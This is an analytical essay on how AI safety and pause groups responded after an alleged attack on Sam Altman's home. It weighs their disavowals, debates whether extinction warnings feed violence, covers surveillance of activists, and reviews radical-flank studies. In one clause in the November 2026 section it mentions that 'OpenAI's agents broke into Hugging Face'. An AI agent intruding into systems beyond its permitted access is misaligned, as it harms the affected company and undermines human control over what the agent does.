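The message count doesn't show what he wrote or when. PauseAI stated that none of the messages contained "explicit calls to violence", which doesn't rule out implicit ones. Goldman quotes one from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many people write such things and mean peaceful action, such as signing a petition, but after the attack it is hard to read the sentence that way. Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, adds that PauseAI confirmed he had posted in the weeks before the attack.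 PauseAI's statement didn't mention this, and the low average could give readers the impression that he had gradually stopped posting.

PauseAI said in its statement that its moderators had once flagged one of his messages as ambiguous and warned him. This is probably the most useful detail in the statement, because the moderators acted before they had an audience to impress. An organisation that didn't mind violent talk would be unlikely to warn someone over an ambiguous remark. People may also ask why nobody did more. Reporting every unclear message to the police would produce many false alarms, but PauseAI gave neither the message's wording nor its date, so outsiders can't judge whether a warning was enough. It may have had good reason to withhold those details, since a criminal case was beginning.

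The next claims are that Moreno-Gama held no role, joined no campaign, attended no event and received no support. Although nobody can prove these claims, a single photograph or payment would disprove them, and neither Goldman nor Duffy reported finding one. Elmore told Goldman that Moreno-Gama had made no progress towards any official position, and pointed out that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise.

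PauseAI banned the suspect after the attack, when he was already in custody, so the ban required no sacrifice and protected nobody. But PauseAI also admitted that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, as the group usually does when it bans someone, and that others stopped the deletion once they realised the police might need them. An organisation that cared only about appearances would have been tempted to leave this out, but users may have noticed messages disappearing, in which case PauseAI had to explain it sooner or later. Investigators can check the admission by comparing what is left on the server with Discord's own records, which makes it better evidence than the condemnation earlier in the statement.

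Much of the rest of the statement is advocacy. PauseAI cited Stuart Russell, members of Congress and the Bank of England to show that worry about AI is not a fringe position, and asserted that most people already want a pause. It then accused commentators of opportunism for using the attack against the movement, though a sceptical reader might feel that PauseAI was using it too. The statement ends by inviting journalists to ask questions. Such an invitation is easier to make than to honour, but PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, did speak to Duffy.

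### What the other groups disclosed

Stop AI reported that Moreno-Gama introduced himself on its forum several months before the attack, then asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. He may have asked out of curiosity, but it was an unusual question for a first conversation with a protest group. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, as the group intended, though it may also have sent a troubled young man away from people who could have argued with him. Stop AI didn't say whether anyone tried to follow up.

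Stop AI also announced that it had removed both of its founders in 2025, after what it called "provocative statements regarding violence". Small groups seldom expel their founders, and Goldman writes that Stop AI lost momentum after Kirchner disappeared. A statement from November 2025 documents his expulsion, so the group did not invent it in April. In April the group claimed that it had always kept to nonviolence, but it described only "the current leadership" as deeply committed to nonviolence in statements as well as actions, implicitly admitting that the previous leaders had fallen short of this.

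The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, issued the shortest response. In *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the attack despicable and indefensible and urged the police to hold those responsible to account. He published the statement on the day of the attack, when few facts were available and nobody had linked the suspect to the institute. This was decent of him, but the statement contains nothing an outsider could check. It also doesn't mention that the institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, which Goldman's article reported five days later. By then, a short note on what the institute's money paid for, and on what conditions, would have been more informative than a second condemnation.

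### How outsiders reacted

Reporters mostly distinguished the organisations from the suspect. Goldman explained how PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI differ, and gave the groups' accounts of the suspect's activity. Duffy wrote that mainstream AI safety groups had quickly distanced themselves, in contrast to social media users who called the attacker a hero. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse those who want to destroy technology by force with those who want to regulate it. The disavowals probably helped by giving reporters specific facts to print, but how much they helped is unknown because there is no comparable attack that nobody disavowed.

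Political allies of the industry were less careful about whom they blamed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". Other users pointed out that AI executives had issued similar warnings. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney whose office is prosecuting Moreno-Gama, also criticised "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, though she didn't single out one side.

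*AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a harsher article in The Dossier, describes the groups' disavowals as apparently sincere but argues that they leave a "logical trap" in place. According to the article, many people in AI safety are utilitarians, who judge acts by their results. If AI really threatens everyone, it argues, a utilitarian should accept extreme measures once petitions and laws have failed, and no leading figure has explained why not. It also treats PauseAI's own figure of 34 messages, which reassured some readers, as a clue to the ideas the suspect had absorbed.

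The argument leaves out whether violence would work, which a utilitarian has to consider. Hurting one executive wouldn't remove the computers, the knowledge or the rival companies, and it would discredit everyone who wants regulation. Many people who fear extinction aren't utilitarians and think murder is wrong whatever it might achieve. The same argument could be made about anyone who believes that abortion kills children or that burning coal will kill millions, and almost all of them obey the law.

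But the critic has found a real weakness in the groups' statements. Stop AI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute called violence contrary to their values or indefensible, without explaining why it would be wrong even if their worst forecasts were correct. A frightened 20-year-old who accepts those forecasts needs that explanation more than a journalist does. Including it might make a disavowal more useful to the movement's own followers, though not much harder to fake.

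OpenAI's reaction was mixed. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, told the San Francisco Standard that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that spreading such ideas has consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at the company, objected publicly. He agreed that the violence was terrible and that a few bad actors may have encouraged it, but thought it harmful to lump all critics together as doomers and imply that they shouldn't voice their concerns. OpenAI later directed Duffy to a second post in which Wolfe took a kinder view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. Lehane had apparently also accepted that people have legitimate reasons to question AI.

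Wolfe's first post is a small example of how a researcher behaves differently from a publicist. He contradicted a senior colleague in a week when the company deserved sympathy. Outsiders can't tell whether his second post was a fair correction or a response to pressure.

Altman was fairly gentle with his critics. He wrote that he empathised with people who distrust technology, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) quotes him as calling fear and anxiety about AI "justified". He also suggested that an unflattering magazine profile published that week might have contributed to the attack, but there is no public evidence that it did.

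### A counterfeit doomer

Some of the violent language that outsiders attribute to AI safety may come from its opponents. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog, connected an X account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI. That group is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a political fund that spends millions against candidates who want to regulate AI. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the account had answered a warning about AI with a picture of a rifle. People associated with the fund later blamed that kind of language for the attack.

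A disavowal doesn't protect against this, because the groups can't expel somebody who never joined. They can publish who speaks for them. Anyone who wants to use a violent post as evidence about AI safety should find out who wrote it, which took two experienced investigators in this case.

OpenAI has also had trouble disavowing the same fund. The company says it has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future and has given it no money. But its president, Greg Brockman, gave the fund $25 million, and Lehane helped to set it up, although he says he no longer takes part in its decisions. An AI policy strategist in Washington reported that congressional offices routinely describe the fund's positions as OpenAI's. The company's denial may be accurate, but officials are judging by the people and money involved. Safety groups that share funders with more radical groups should expect officials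 to treat their denials the same way.

### Does talk of extinction feed violence?

Weiss-Blatt makes the accusation most directly. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but thinks repeated warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose. She singles out Yudkowsky and asks how long those who spread panic can avoid responsibility for what follows.

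Abrams, who studies extremism, spreads the responsibility more widely. She argues that people who expect the end of the world will take greater risks and accept more extreme acts to prevent it, and can come to see ordinary moral rules as irrelevant. She draws parallels with the Islamic State and with white supremacists who hope to hasten society's collapse. But she attributes much of the frightening language about AI to the industry's own leaders, including Altman, Musk and Peter Thiel. She wants companies to describe the risks openly and soberly.

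But she also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they believed they were living in the end times. If that belief often led to violence, there would be far more violence. At most, apocalyptic beliefs contribute to violence only in combination with something else, such as isolation, mental illness or a belief that force is justified. Moreno-Gama's lawyer and parents blame a mental health crisis. The Islamic State also told its followers whom to kill, whereas Yudkowsky and PauseAI tell theirs to support a treaty or call a politician.

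Abrams cites a newer study in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*, published in November 2026 by GNET, a research network on online extremism. The study found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This is relevant but doesn't settle the dispute, because angry or desperate people may be more inclined both to fear technology and to approve of violence, without either causing the other. Telling a pollster that violence is sometimes acceptable is also very different from committing it.

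Some AI-related violence has little to do with fear of extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone attacked the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Princeton researchers had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Residents who object to data centres mostly complain about noise and electricity bills, and they would still have those grievances if safety researchers stopped mentioning extinction.

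Brennan describes how fear of AI can also do subtler damage, by making it hard for people who think humanity may soon die out to care about an ordinary career. Few of them have the skills to work on AI safety, so some drift from one badly run project to another, and the unlucky ones fall in with a group that exploits them. This suggests that the movement should worry less about the wording of its disavowals and more about what it offers people it has frightened but can't employ.

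PauseAI replies to its critics that organised protest meets this need. It argues that without peaceful movements, people would still be frightened, but they would be isolated and have nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise told Goldman that the attack made it more important "to give people something other than violence to do". Lubrano gives the idea some historical support. The Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, turned to breaking machines after their complaints about how employers introduced the machines were ignored.

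The idea is plausible, but the April case raises doubts about it. Moreno-Gama had found two peaceful organisations, and if the charges are true, neither restrained him. One defence is that he was never more than marginally involved in either group. Another is that nobody can count the people whom a petition or march has kept from doing something worse, though critics can't count the people whom warnings have radicalised either.

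The reply also creates an obligation that the groups haven't fully met. A movement that claims to restrain desperate people can't just ban someone who worries its moderators. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, which supports student AI safety groups, came closest to accepting this. He thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack, but said that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for permission to do something extreme, and that preventing this has to be "an active, ongoing effort". Without lowering their estimates of the danger, researchers can help by stating their uncertainty, naming the lawful remedies they support, and explaining why violence would make those remedies less likely.

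### Protest and surveillance by November 2026

The attack didn't stop the protest groups from growing. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a newspaper report from the autumn, says PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups were about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and 681 in the week Coxon resigned. Alarming news about AI explains this surge better than anything PauseAI wrote in April, but the connection with Moreno-Gama evidently didn't put off new volunteers. In October, KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters that was part of a nationwide protest.

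Pull the Plug, a newer British group with about 300 members, interrupts industry events, a tactic other AI campaigns have rejected. Shouting at a dinner is not violent, but PauseAI may soon have to explain how it differs from one more group with a similar name.

Police and companies have begun to watch the whole movement more closely. The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) summarises a WIRED report from May that American law enforcement was treating "anti-tech extremism" as a potential threat. In August Boguslaw (2026), an investigative reporter for the American Prospect, examined three private intelligence firms that sell information on critics of AI and data centres. He concluded that a lawful march past the offices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with Yudkowsky among the marchers, would meet all three firms' criteria.

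In his next article, in September, Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists, and called its approach "pre-crime". The documents support part of this. A job advertisement on Anthropic's recruitment page lists "activism" among the global threats to track, alongside terrorism and crime. In a podcast interview, the company's security managers described learning from an outside service that a protest had moved forward, which gave them an hour to take an executive around it. One of them said he wanted to predict and prevent threats instead of reacting to them.

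"Pre-crime" is Boguslaw's label, however, and avoiding a crowd is ordinary security work. The interview also dates from 2025, so the April attack can't have started the monitoring. None of this evidence shows that Anthropic keeps files on people merely because they criticise it, though a reader might easily conclude that from the Common Dreams headline *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. But Anthropic didn't respond to Boguslaw's request for comment, and by listing activism next to terrorism it has given activists an understandable reason to suspect the worst.

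The practical danger is that companies will report too many people. Boguslaw recounts that Anthropic told San Francisco police about a man who had written to its model Claude that he had a gun and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". The man told a newspaper he was joking. Anthropic was right to take the message seriously, but it refused to show police the conversation, citing its policy. That made it harder for them to judge whether he meant it. A legal expert told Common Dreams that as AI companies become more hated, they face more pressure to report people the police have no reason to pursue.

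Disavowing violence hasn't exempted lawful groups from surveillance. PauseAI US plans its protests with the authorities and the security staff of the buildings involved. This is a better answer to surveillance than disavowal, because a company that hears about a march from its organisers has little need to pay someone else to find out about it.

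## Whether a discredited neighbour harms the rest

Advocates of visible separation assume that AI safety researchers lose credibility when people connect them with protesters, rationalists or effective altruists. Some critics think the loss is small, or even that a radical group makes everyone else look reasonable. Social scientists have tested both ideas in other fields and found that past contact with a disgraced person can damage a career, but that a radical protest group seems to do its moderate neighbours little harm and may help them slightly.

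### The Hollywood blacklist

In the early 1950s Hollywood blacklisted 300 actors, writers and others it suspected of being communists. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied people who were not on the list but had once worked with someone who was. Stanford GSB (2010), the business school where Rao taught, reports that these artists' chances of finding work fell by 13%, so a 60% chance of a job would have become about 52%. Their chances fell even if the two had worked together before the list existed, when the artist could not have been defying it. For actors who had worked with a writer who was later blacklisted, the drop was about 20%.

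Success didn't reliably protect people. Artists who had appeared in one of the ten most popular films lost 16%, compared with 10% for similar artists in less successful films. Oscar winners lost only 9%. Fame may have made a connection easier to notice, and an award may have given employers a reason to hire the person anyway. If AI safety is similar, respect from other scientists will protect a researcher better than a large public following.

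The study compares careers after the fact, so the contact may not explain the whole loss. People who chose to work together may have shared political opinions, or made the kinds of films that studios no longer wanted. But a studio that didn't believe an actor was a communist might still avoid hiring him for fear that others would object. A Senate aide deciding whether to invite a researcher to a hearing may have the same fear.

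The artists couldn't undo a film they had already made, so these figures show that a connection can be harmful, but not whether cutting it would have helped.

### Contrast and guilt by association

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of its moderates. It could make the moderates seem more reasonable by comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Or people's dislike of the radicals could spread to the moderates, an effect called assimilation, which is close to what most people mean by guilt by association.

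Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested which effect is larger. In their first experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which held peaceful demonstrations. The researchers independently varied the first group's demands and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals, and it either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat lorries and sometimes advocated violence against farmers.

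Support for the peaceful animal rights group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group used radical tactics, and 5.01 when it didn't. In a second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, the averages were 73 out of 100 when the other group was radical and 69 when it wasn't. People saw the peaceful group as less radical when the other group used radical tactics, and felt they had more in common with it. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them, from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment.

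The neighbour's demands had almost no effect on support for the peaceful group. Even a climate group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year did the peaceful group no measurable harm. Simpson and colleagues suspect the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they ask for. This is mildly reassuring for AI safety researchers who worry that PauseAI's demand to halt AI development makes them look extreme.

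*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments with invented newspaper articles. In one, 485 people in Britain read about two groups that wanted a university to serve greener food. In the other, 455 people in the United States read about two groups that opposed fracking. Each article described two peaceful groups, two violent groups, or one of each. The violent British group harassed people who ignored its petition and injured a security guard, while the violent American one vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed a company's property.

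In Britain, support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 out of 7 beside another peaceful group to 4.12 beside a violent one. In the United States, the rise from 3.56 to 3.83 was small enough to be chance, although people who already cared about the environment supported the peaceful group significantly more when it was beside a violent one. The American result was clearer for the violent group, which scored 1.91 beside a peaceful group and 2.70 beside another violent one.

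Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no difference. The table gives the effect of a radical neighbour on support for the moderate group in each experiment, in standard deviations so that the different scales can be compared.

| Experiment | People compared | Effect on support for moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | +0.14 |
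| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | +0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | +0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | +0.16 (could be chance) |
| Kane, United States | 127 | +0.03 (could be chance) |

An effect of 0.50 means that the average person who read about a radical neighbour supported the moderates more than about 69% of the readers who had not. With an effect of 0.14, that falls to about 56%. Kane's sample was so small that the result could be wrong by about 0.35 in either direction, so the result counts against an effect as large as 0.50 but is compatible with one of 0.14.

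*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports a much larger French experiment with 8,001 participants. It found no evidence that reading about activists who blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure made people more supportive of a moderate climate group. Together, the experiments suggest that moderates gain either a little or nothing from a radical neighbour.

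Simpson's and Dasch's teams compared a radical neighbour with a peaceful one, never with no neighbour, so their experiments don't show that moderates are better off with radicals than without them. Participants also read about both groups within minutes, which makes a contrast easy to see. Someone who hears about an attack in April and meets a safety researcher in October may remember only that both were worried about AI. Simpson and colleagues warn that such a gap could make assimilation more likely. They found a trace of assimilation in their climate experiment, where the neighbour's radical tactics reduced support for the peaceful group after they controlled for how readers thought other people felt about that group.

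### The Just Stop Oil surveys

Real protests are harder to study. In November 2022 members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the motorway around London by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey the same people before and after the protests. Among the 1,415 people who answered both surveys, support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

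A before-and-after survey gives weak evidence of cause because it has no comparison group that missed the protests. Other events that fortnight could have produced the same rise. The United Nations climate summit, COP27, began the day before the protests and continued for a week after them, so climate change was getting heavy news coverage anyway. Answering the first survey may also have made people notice both organisations, which could have changed their answers to the second. The 326 original participants who didn't answer again may have reacted differently from those who did.

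Social Change Lab tried to rule out the summit as the cause. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth, but they didn't become more supportive of climate policies. If the summit had been responsible, one would expect that support to grow too. This is a reasonable argument, but people who followed the news more closely that fortnight could have learned more about both organisations. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil didn't make people more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth.

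People with a stake in the result have quoted it with more confidence. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents a rise from 50.4% to 53.7% as evidence of a radical-flank effect. The figures are genuine, but they come from one question about whether people supported the goals of Friends of the Earth. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it benefits if people believe that such protest helps other climate groups.

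### Harm to the cause

A moderate group can gain support even as its cause loses support. Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, who helped run the experiments on animal rights and climate groups, had earlier worked with Chloe Kovacheff on six experiments about extreme protest. Stanford GSB reports that such protest made people identify less with causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to Donald Trump. French participants also became less willing to support measures such as a carbon tax, and their support fell further when the protest was more extreme.

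Other researchers found the opposite for climate change. In an experiment with 511 people in Britain, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), people who read about activists blockading and spray-painting a building disliked the activists but became more concerned about climate change than people who read about a peaceful rally. Jarren Nylund, who led the study, suggested that climate change may be so widely accepted as a problem that people keep supporting action even when they dislike the protesters.

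Any damage may also be temporary. In *The impact of protest*, Montague reports that attitudes towards animals worsened after a disruptive animal rights protest, particularly among people who knew most about it, but that the effect had disappeared six months later. AI safety groups that rush to repair their reputation after bad publicity may therefore get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

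### Applying this to AI safety

Searches turn up no radical-flank study of AI activism. The nearest work is about messages rather than groups. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that telling the public directly about existential risk may be a poor way to mobilise people, and reports little strong evidence that prominent warnings had increased interest in regulation. The paper predates the resignations and warnings of September 2026, and it doesn't address whether a protester's conduct changes what people think of a researcher.

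Almost everyone in the protest studies was an ordinary member of the public, whereas AI safety researchers often need to convince professors and officials. Professors can judge the research itself, but officials also have to consider what their opponents would say about a meeting with the researchers. The Hollywood study is a better guide to how officials would react because it concerns people who decided whom to hire and could be blamed for the choice.

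The sociologist Herbert Haines's study of donations to American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970 gives a more hopeful answer. According to Social Change Lab's summary, white donors gave more to moderate groups as more radical ones grew. A foundation may similarly prefer to support a quiet research institute once it has seen fringe groups. But Haines couldn't test what donors would have given without the radicals, and donors had other reasons to support a movement that was winning.

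None of the experiments asked what people think of moderates after an alleged attempt to murder an executive. Just Stop Oil inconvenienced drivers, and the invented groups harassed people or damaged property. The closest evidence is research cited by Dasch and colleagues, which found that the Green Party received fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage, although the party had not carried it out. They also cite a study that connected radical flanks with more repression of both radicals and moderates. Lawful AI protesters already experience some of this, since police and private security firms watch them too.

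A contrast also requires that people can tell the groups apart. Social Change Lab suspects that radical flanks are most useful in large movements, such as the climate movement, where the factions are clearly different. Friends of the Earth was a household name in Britain long before Just Stop Oil existed. Few people outside AI safety can tell PauseAI from PauseAI US, or either of them from Stop AI. METR, which doesn't hold protests, should be easier to distinguish from all three. But Simpson and colleagues expect that moderates could lose support if opponents convince the public that two groups are really one.

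A contrast effect requires two groups that pursue the same goal by different means, and many of the field's embarrassing neighbours aren't a radical flank in this sense. The fraud committed by Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to the same movement, is unlikely to make safety researchers seem more reasonable. The same is true of a rationalist's defence of race science. In these cases the blacklist is a better comparison, and it suggests that the connection can only hurt.

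### Whether distance helps

None of these studies directly tested the effect of disavowing another group. The moderate groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments never mentioned the radicals. The researchers predict that an explicit separation would have strengthened the contrast and helped the moderates more.

The American experiment by Dasch and colleagues hints at the opposite. Its articles said that the two groups had once been a single organisation, which split over tactics, while the British articles mentioned no shared past. Only the British results showed a clear gain for the peaceful group from having a violent neighbour. Publicising a split shows that the moderates objected to the radicals' methods, but also that the two used to work together. PauseAI US has the same difficulty when it explains its break with Stop AI's founders.

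This is only a hint because the experiments also differed in country, topic and the seriousness of the violence. Dasch and colleagues propose testing it properly by describing the same groups as either distant or allied. A version for AI safety would not be difficult to run. Researchers could ask congressional staff to rate an invented institute after reading about an attack on an AI executive. Some staff would also read that the institute had condemned the attack, some would read that it had refused to work with the group involved long before the attack, and some would read nothing more. A control group would read only about the institute, which would show whether the attack had lowered its ratings at all.

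Until someone does this, safety researchers have more reason to make their conduct visibly different from a discredited neighbour's than to issue more statements. In the experiments, people responded to a group's tactics even when the group never commented on its neighbour. An institute that publishes careful measurements and has never blockaded an entrance already shows this difference.

### Moderates and radicals in AI safety

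People in AI safety disagree about whether to work as moderates or radicals, and reputation is only part of the argument. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has argued for working as a moderate on grounds that don't depend on public opinion. By moderates he means people who look for relatively cheap safety measures and try to persuade AI companies to adopt them. Radicals campaign for much larger changes, such as a pause in development.

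Shlegeris argues that moderates' work helps them think clearly about AI. They have to persuade well-informed people inside the companies, who will notice mistakes, so they need to understand details such as how one company's internal politics differ from another's. He thinks radicals have less use for such details and often imagine the companies as faceless villains heading carelessly for disaster. If he is right, moderates have a reason to keep working as they do even if radicals don't harm their reputation. But Daniel Kokotajlo has warned that moderates may grow too close to the companies to oppose them.

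A PauseAI volunteer who used to work in machine learning disputed this description. The volunteer pointed to a campaign about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and said the organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel. The volunteer conceded that it was hard to have a real conversation with people at the leading companies while protesting against them, but defended some anger because the companies are imposing risks on everyone else without asking for consent. Another reader thought that most thoughtful radicals saw the companies much as Shlegeris does.

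The volunteer didn't think the field had to choose. They described radicals and moderates as a "pincer movement", in which the radicals make an audience readier to listen to the moderates. The volunteer said they protested to state their real opinion, and the theory only made them worry less about the harm they might do if they had picked the wrong side. Activists who asked for more than they wanted, just to make others look reasonable, would be deceiving the public, and moderates who had agreed to it would share the blame if anyone found out.

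A climate activist from Singapore, who later worked on AI safety, deliberately combined moderate advocacy with the threat of radical action. In a reply to Social Change Lab's report, the activist explained that a controversial protest in 2020 was meant to supply that threat, because the two together would achieve more than moderate advocacy alone. Singapore announced a carbon tax of $80 and a goal of net zero emissions by 2050 after a year of organising. Many governments adopted similar goals in those years, so the protest may have had little to do with it. The activist estimated the protest's value, but said the estimate could be 100 to 1,000 times too high or too low.

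Other people in the field fear that the public will judge all of them by their worst member or most alarming statement. One critic of PauseAI's protests recalled that opponents had made heavy use of Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that governments should enforce an international ban on advanced AI even in the face of nuclear retaliation. The critic accepted that nobody can prevent every misrepresentation, but thought some actions make it too easy, and wanted PauseAI to study how the public saw the group before it held more protests.

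An activist replied that the critic could find out by handing out leaflets in a busy street in a PauseAI T-shirt and recording people's reactions. From experience, the activist expected most people to dislike AI already and to be suspicious mainly if they thought the leafleter was in favour of it. The activist expected the most common objection to be that nothing can be done. These observations are useful, but people who stop to talk to a campaigner aren't a representative sample, and their reactions don't show how an official would respond to a researcher who has never campaigned with PauseAI.

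Some effective altruists are troubled most by the comparison with animal welfare. One of them guessed that PETA, an animal rights group famous for offensive publicity, does more harm than good, but admitted to being no expert and accepted that confrontation sometimes works. The same person also worried about a bias against public campaigning. People concerned about AI had taken more than ten years to seriously consider whether anyone should try to slow it down, and the writer suspected that a distaste for such "dirty and tedious" work might be part of the reason.
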